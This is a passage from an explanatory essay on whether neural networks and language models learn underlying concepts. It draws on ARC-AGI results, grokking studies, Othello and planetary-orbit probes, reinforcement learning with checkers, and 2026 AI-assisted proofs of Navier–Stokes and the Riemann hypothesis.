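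The networks had not memorised the answers, because the correct outputs for the test inputs were not in the training data. But the search for each rule took place mostly during training, when gradient descent adjusted the network and the task's label to fit the examples. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 41% with its original training data, and 31% when ARC Prize left out the 560 other tasks and trained it only on the test tasks' own examples. The network had learned hundreds of particular rules from a few examples each, but it needed further training to find the rule of a new task.

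### From 3% to 92.5%

Language models have since overtaken these small networks. In May 2025, the best score ARC Prize had reported on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. By September, a system built around xAI's Grok 4 had reached 29.4%. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of tasks, at $0.20 per task. By July 2026, ARC Prize had recorded a score of 92.5%, so claims from 2025 that neural networks can't solve such tasks are out of date.

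ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all the games, but the best language model at release scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

### Harness, compute and practice

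GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. The 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats it as the score to compare with other models. The 99.9% score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a game.

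As with the Sudoku network that went from 7% to 89%, only the procedure around the model changed. Both scores here are real measurements, but they have different uses. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the higher score shows that this model could find the rules of almost all the games with suitable support. Neither score shows how much of the work the model would do in some other setting.

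Scores also depend on compute, because a system can make up for poor guesses by making many and discarding those that don't fit the example pairs. A system that finds the rule on its first attempt could get the same score, but would probably cope much better with longer rules. Scores are therefore more informative when the cost per task is known. ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, cost $1.48 per task on ARC-AGI-1, including training.

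Practice on similar tasks is the hardest of the three to assess. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, and anyone can generate more in the same style. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were publishing their ARC scores, so developers had a good reason to train for this kind of puzzle. Keeping the test tasks hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn what kinds of rules the designers prefer.

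Knowing those rules makes the search much smaller. In the example with 50 basic operations, learning which five are likely cuts the number of combinations of five from 312 million to 3,125. People have this advantage too, because Chollet built ARC from ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can quickly find a new combination of familiar ideas. It is much weaker evidence that the system could find an idea like the one behind the Miller–Rabin test, which nobody could have reached by combining symmetry, colours and counting.

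## Does a model that predicts well hold the concept behind the data?

A network can score well on puzzles by following the rule or by using shortcuts that happen to work on the test, and the score doesn't show which. If researchers generated the training data from a rule they know, they can look for that rule inside the network and check whether the network's answers depend on it.

### Right answers long after memorising

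*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to complete tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 4 comes after 3. Training included only some of the equations, and the network had to work out the others.

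A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on new equations barely rose until about 100,000 updates, and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, also modulo 97, the networks memorised their training equations but didn't generalise within 100,000 updates, even when trained on 95% of the table.

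### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one of these networks adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 updates, it added nearly all the other pairs correctly. The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

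The same method works with a modulus of 7, where 5 + 4 gives 2:

1. Each number becomes an angle. One step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
2. The network combines these using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. A similar identity gives the sine.
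3. For each possible answer, the network calculates the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. The network does the same at other frequencies, where each number moves two or three steps around the circle instead of one, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
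| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with a modulus of 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

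They then tested whether the network's answers depended on these circles. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score because they connect the right answers to a particular method.

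The sudden improvement also had a gradual cause. For the first 1,400 updates, the network memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, it built up the circles while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The parity networks of Barak and colleagues similarly made progress that wasn't visible in their error. Accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so favours solutions with smaller parameters.

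The network has learned this concept exactly, but only for one finite table. It has no symbol for 200, and it can't add on a clock with 114 hours, which anyone who understands clock arithmetic could do right away.

### Several circuits for the same sum

Later work confirmed the circles but found that networks use them in more than one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which different training settings led a network to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and some networks did both.

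McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow the same general scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that any whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer fits well in every group. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

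*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains how the frequencies emerge. At the start of training, each artificial neuron contains a random mixture of them. The paper proves for a simplified network that the frequency with the best combination of initial strength and alignment grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels out across many neurons, as in a majority vote.

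The algorithm may even be partly in place before the network can solve new problems. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that had failed to generalise because many of their training answers were wrong. The networks scored 0.40%, but when the researchers measured the angles in their parameters and put them into an idealised version of the circle method, it got 95.8% of the answers right. Because the researchers supplied the form of the method themselves, the failed networks contained useful pieces of the solution rather than a working one.

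It is less clear why gradient descent finds circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive them from statistics of the training data. The circles aren't specific to number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers uses the same trigonometric identities.

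### A board inside a list of moves

The legal moves in a board game depend on the position, which a list of moves does not show, whereas in modular addition the inputs determine the answer directly. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model would reconstruct the board position.

The model learned from games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares, with no board, disc colours or rules.

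In new games, the model's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the state of the board from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

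A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's activity during a game until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. Changing a disc's colour can change which moves are legal. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. After the intervention, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

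Probe results also depend on how researchers describe the concept. Li and colleagues found that simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong about more than 20% of the squares. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes work if they are trained to label squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". These labels suit the model better because it plays both sides in turn. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the concept in the wrong form.

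### A whole board, or enough of one?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the Othello results as evidence that the model keeps track of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this less certain, because it reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer model. A single layer cannot work through thirty moves in order, flipping discs after each one, so at least some of the board must be recoverable through quicker approximations.

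In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the model's inductive bias instead of its internal activity. They reasoned that a model that has learned to represent games as boards should also use boards when it learns something new from a few examples.

To apply their inductive-bias probe to Othello, the researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the model further on 100 labelled games, see which labels it gives to other games, and repeat this with new random labels. The model should always give the same label to games that reach the same board by different routes, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards.

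Vafa and colleagues scored transformers on whether they treated identical Othello boards alike and whether they told different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first property and 0.62 on the second. A transformer of the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the model rely more on the state of the board.

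The model was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.63), as one would expect if it had learned mainly the features that affect legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a different type of network to output the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They also cite a 2024 analysis that describes an Othello model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules of thumb.

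In the same paper, however, training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%, so it had learned a good deal about the board that it could use elsewhere. The random-label task is also unusually artificial, and the games in that test were only ten moves long. The two views may be compatible, since enough rules of thumb could reconstruct most of the board most of the time.

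### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main example was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicts where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The law also applies to problems that ellipses don't cover, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

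The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a set of predictions accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

They then applied a version of their probe to see whether the model generalised from the planets' positions, velocities and masses, the quantities that matter in Newton's physics. They created 100 small datasets, each assigning numbers to orbits with a simple formula based on these quantities. After further training on each dataset, the model gave similar numbers to orbits in very different states, and different numbers to orbits in nearly the same state.

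Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the model to predict the force itself and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. The formulas probably mean that no simple law fitted the predictions. The search method worked, because it found Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true positions, velocities and masses.

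A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the model two true values of the force from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula that best matched its predictions made the force fall exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

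In a small version of the test, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of their predictions were poor, even though their training data surely included Newton's law. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models also had to recognise that the law applied. The test covered only models from 2025.

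### Newton's law from two positions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit model failed and found that a few changes to the training produced a model much closer to Newton's law.

The first problem was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the model had to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned the spacing only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

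This caused small errors to build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the models to recover from such errors. With the noise, they predicted orbits more accurately than models that used intervals.

However, the models had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces. When a model had access to 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the model's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When the model had access to only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

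A model that sees only two of a planet's positions has to calculate the sun's pull to predict the next one well, whereas a model that sees 100 can continue the curve. If the planet kept moving in a straight line, its next position would be its current one plus the distance it had just moved. Gravity changes this by the acceleration times the square of the time step. In the units Liu and colleagues used, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. A straight line would then take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

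The models given more positions also made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for the most accurate predictions can therefore make a model less likely to learn the deeper law.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler setting than Vafa and colleagues. Every sun had the same mass, so their models had to learn only how the force depends on position, not on mass. They also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the test of generalisation to new tasks. And they limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can learn the force when its inductive bias is suitable, but a scientist who didn't yet know the law would have had less reason to choose that limit.

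### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

Nobody can write down an exact rule for most everyday concepts, so researchers have to compare a model's answers with one another or with human judgements. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define correctly. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

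Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time, and a few questions will reveal it. If a model can go wrong in ways no person would, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept. They call passing without that understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

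"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

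| Task after a correct definition | Average share wrong | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper reports a classification result of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so about 28% of the answers were wrong.

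Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to write an example that did or didn't fit a concept, then asked it separately whether the example fitted. The second answer contradicted the first about 11% of the time on average, with rates ranging from less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

People can also define a concept and misapply it, as when someone calls 91 prime, so Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter standard. A model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before they assumed that it understood the concept. This made later answers only modestly more reliable. They answer the objection that their tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Scores from people on the same questions would be more convincing, especially for the psychology examples, where the correct answers came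 from experts' judgements of Reddit posts.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these error rates may be far too high for the models of 2026.

### Why some concepts are exact and others patchy

The different results make sense if training keeps whatever lowers the loss most easily. In modular addition, memorising the answers to the 3,800 or so training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, while a few circles can produce all of them. Weight decay favoured the circles, and the network had nothing else to learn. Rules of thumb helped little, because an answer that is off by one is as wrong as any other wrong answer.

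The Othello model could predict well without the full concept, because only the legal moves affected its loss and many different boards allow the same legal moves. For the orbit model, ellipses gave better predictions than the concept did whenever its input included enough of the past.

A language model learns thousands of concepts under all these conditions at once, so it may well have learned some exactly and others only partly. Definitions are especially easy to learn in isolation, because many web pages repeat them in nearly the same words. A model can predict the definition of a rhyme scheme without knowing how any word sounds, but it needs that knowledge to write a poem that follows the scheme. In pretraining, the definition and the poem are separate predictions in separate documents, and the loss includes no penalty for a mismatch between them.

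## What does trial and error with a checker add to learning from text?

Pretraining teaches a model to match the text even when the text is wrong, as in Beren's example of a bad proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A checker, such as a program that runs code on test cases or a proof assistant that verifies every step of an argument, can reject bad code or proofs. Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts to train the model on its own attempts.

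### Guess, check, adjust

The model writes several attempts at the same problem, the checker scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the change for each attempt depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose one of eight attempts is right. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens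 on exactly the problems beyond the model's current ability.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes about 1/p attempts on average, as with the programs that GPT-5 proposed. For long solutions, p can be extremely small. The table shows a solution with 20 steps that must all be right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Average attempts until a success |
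|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | a million |
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

At a million attempts per second, the first success in the last row would take about three million years. Pretraining therefore has to make p large enough for trial and error to work. Raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90% makes the first success arrive more than 100,000 times sooner.

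### When worked examples are rare

Most answers in ordinary text don't show the steps that led to them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied how a model can still learn from the few that do. They trained transformers to predict the parity of a string of bits. In one experiment with 50 bits, a quarter of the training examples gave the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely output was still no more accurate than chance.

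The model had learned the written-out method but seldom used it. In 1,000 typical examples, the 250 long ones always begin by copying the first bit, because the running result after one bit is that bit. The 750 short answers look random to the model, and about 375 of them equal the first bit. So of the roughly 625 outputs that begin with the first bit, 375 stop there and 250 continue. A model that always picks the most likely next token therefore stops there too. By the same calculation, long examples must make up more than a third of the data before continuing becomes more likely than stopping, and this threshold matched the experiments.

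Reinforcement learning changes these proportions. If the model samples 1,000 outputs and training keeps only the correct ones, it keeps all 250 long outputs but only half of the 750 short ones. The share of long outputs rises from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. Each round doubles the odds of a long output, so a model that starts at 1% needs six rounds to pass the threshold, and one that starts at one in a million needs 19. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a tiny amount of extra training.

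Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for linear predictors. It holds only if long examples are not exponentially rare, because pretraining first has to learn the method from them. In a harder test, on seven-digit multiplication, only 10% of the examples showed the working. Pretraining never learned the method in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no working method to reinforce. In some easier multiplication tests, accuracy rose from almost zero to 100% during reinforcement learning. The model had learned the method from the training text, but someone who looked only at its preferred answers would have concluded that reinforcement learning had taught it to multiply.

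### Revealing part of the solution

Amani and colleagues devised a task, the chain of parities, in which the worked examples are too few to teach the method. The model receives 16 bits. For each one, it writes a free bit, which it can choose, and then a check bit, which must equal the parity of the input bit, the free bit and the previous check bit. If the first two input bits are 1 and 0 and the model chooses 1 as its free bit both times, the check bits are 0 and 1. One wrong check bit makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that guesses the check bits succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts.

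Amani and colleagues trained a language model with about a billion parameters on 1,024 solved examples. It learned the format but not the rule. Reinforcement learning then also failed because fully correct answers were too rare.

Their alternative begins by showing the model nearly the whole solution and asking only for the last step, which a random guess gets right half the time. Once the model succeeds often enough, training hides one more step, and this repeats until the whole solution is hidden. In the ideal case, the model needs 16 searches of about two attempts each instead of one search of 65,536 attempts. The model learned the task in fewer than 700 updates.

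The gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, a model of the same size scored 36.7% after imitation and standard reinforcement learning, and 43.2% when the second stage revealed partial solutions. Models that already solved nearly all the training problems gained nothing. The method also needs a complete solution to reveal, which nobody has for an open problem.

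### Does the model end up able to solve more?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model (one that has had no reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 over the two problems has risen from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is about 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

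Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this pattern throughout *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The pattern also appeared in programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Training a model on solutions from a stronger model did increase the number of problems it could solve.

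ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached a more optimistic conclusion after continuing reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model kept learning to solve more problems on some difficult tasks, but its gains levelled off on others.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a set of programming problems called DELTA. One family comes from a video game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. One factory, for instance, must accept only tapes that contain green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language for these factories, so no model could have read programs in it. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

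Standard reinforcement learning made no progress, as the 1/p argument predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 updates, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, so they switched to giving credit only for fully correct programs. Accuracy barely changed for another 450 updates, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%, much like the late jumps in networks that learn modular addition.

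This is good evidence that the set of problems a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts can grow. But much of the gain came from partial credit, which scored nearly right programs above hopeless ones. On a harder family of factory problems, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, but almost none that required a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a ball's path repeats perfectly.

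### What the newer experiments add

Average scores can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during standard reinforcement learning. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve others, so the total barely reflected the gain. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on hard problems extends what a model can solve but makes it forget easier ones. It also found that the model's internal representations hardly change during this training, which fits the view that most of the concepts come from pretraining.

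Training on a few solutions from a teacher can make reinforcement learning more effective. Cai and colleagues chose ten problems that a model rarely solved and ten that it had not solved in 256 attempts, and trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base model's across five models. Standard reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point.

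The two sides may partly be describing the same process in different words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model gains new abilities by getting better at small steps it can already do. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model can already do every step, but it would solve the whole problem only about once in 4.5 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would solve the problem 21% of the time.

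A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any solution. But trial and error is far more likely to find a solution with a probability of one in a thousand than one with a probability of one in 10²⁰. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work concluding that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability.

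### From easy Erdős problems to a Millennium Prize

Research mathematics is a harder test of new ideas, because the training text can't already contain the finished solution. But a problem's reputation can be misleading. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and late in 2025 two companies claimed that their models had solved some of the open ones. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that both claims were weaker than they first appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5 had found existing solutions online that others had overlooked. Aristotle, a model from the company Harmonic, did prove a version of problem 124 in six hours, but the mathematician Thomas Bloom said it was about as difficult as a competition problem. Terence Tao added that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

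Progress since then is much harder to dismiss. As Understanding AI recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had settled a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture about unit distances. In October the company released 722 manuscripts at once, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain errors.

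The Navier–Stokes problem came between these. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down, and published both a written proof and a Lean version.

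International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 copies of OpenAI's system first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. Roughly 10,000 copies then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the text Llama 3.1 405B learned from, and it allows far too few attempts to find a long proof by blind guessing.

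NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct. The Clay Institute had not recognised it by 21 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

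There is good reason to think this proof followed a known path. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already working on the problem with the help of AI models. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of their progress, and even a rumour can help a search by showing which direction is worth the effort. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's system reached its answer by the same route as theirs. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Some critics also accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had entered into its tools, which the company denies.

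### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note in place of a conventional paper.

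Lean can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to check that the code states the right theorem. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools had matched the theorem to the library's own version of the hypothesis, and separate programs had checked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a much broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. By early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize.

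Very few people expected this so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Anthropic said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to one.

The checker helps to explain how such a long proof is possible. Suppose a model gets each line right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others. It would write 17 million flawless lines about once in 10⁷³⁸ attempts. If a checker tests each line as the model writes it, only about 1,700 lines need a second try. As in the chain of parities, checking each step divides one infeasible search into many easy ones. However, the checker can confirm only that a step is valid, not that it helps to prove the theorem. Someone or something still has to choose which intermediate results to aim for, and in a hard proof that choice is likely to contain the new idea.

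### A new concept or a new combination?

Before the announcement, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude found one of these.

The few details available sound more like a combination. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes Alpöge's timeline of the work, which includes determinants, divisibility calculations and theta lifts, an established technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long a chain of theta lifts should be, which is a choice within a known method, though one detail reveals little about a proof of this size. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but he wrote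 that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not mastered some of the mathematics.

Others see a larger step. OpenAI's October results included a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, of the University of Oxford, never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime. He calls the full proof a "very big leap forward" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said a proof mathematicians could understand would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

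There is no sharp line between a concept and a combination. The Miller–Rabin test was a new idea even though it builds on a fact about remainders that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. A better way to judge these proofs is by whether they contain something that other mathematicians can state briefly and use elsewhere, as they could a hard concept. So far nobody has extracted much from them. Javier Gómez-Serrano, of Brown University, said of the Navier–Stokes proof that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", although he thinks a rewritten version could advance the field. James Maynard, of Oxford, was delighted that someone had settled the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

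A checker rewards a proof for being valid, not for being short or clear, so searching with one doesn't push a system toward ideas that people can reuse. The 17 million lines may contain such an idea, or they may be a very long arrangement of familiar techniques. Alpöge says he intends to simplify the argument and explain it himself.

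## Could a model trained on older text reach the concepts that came next?

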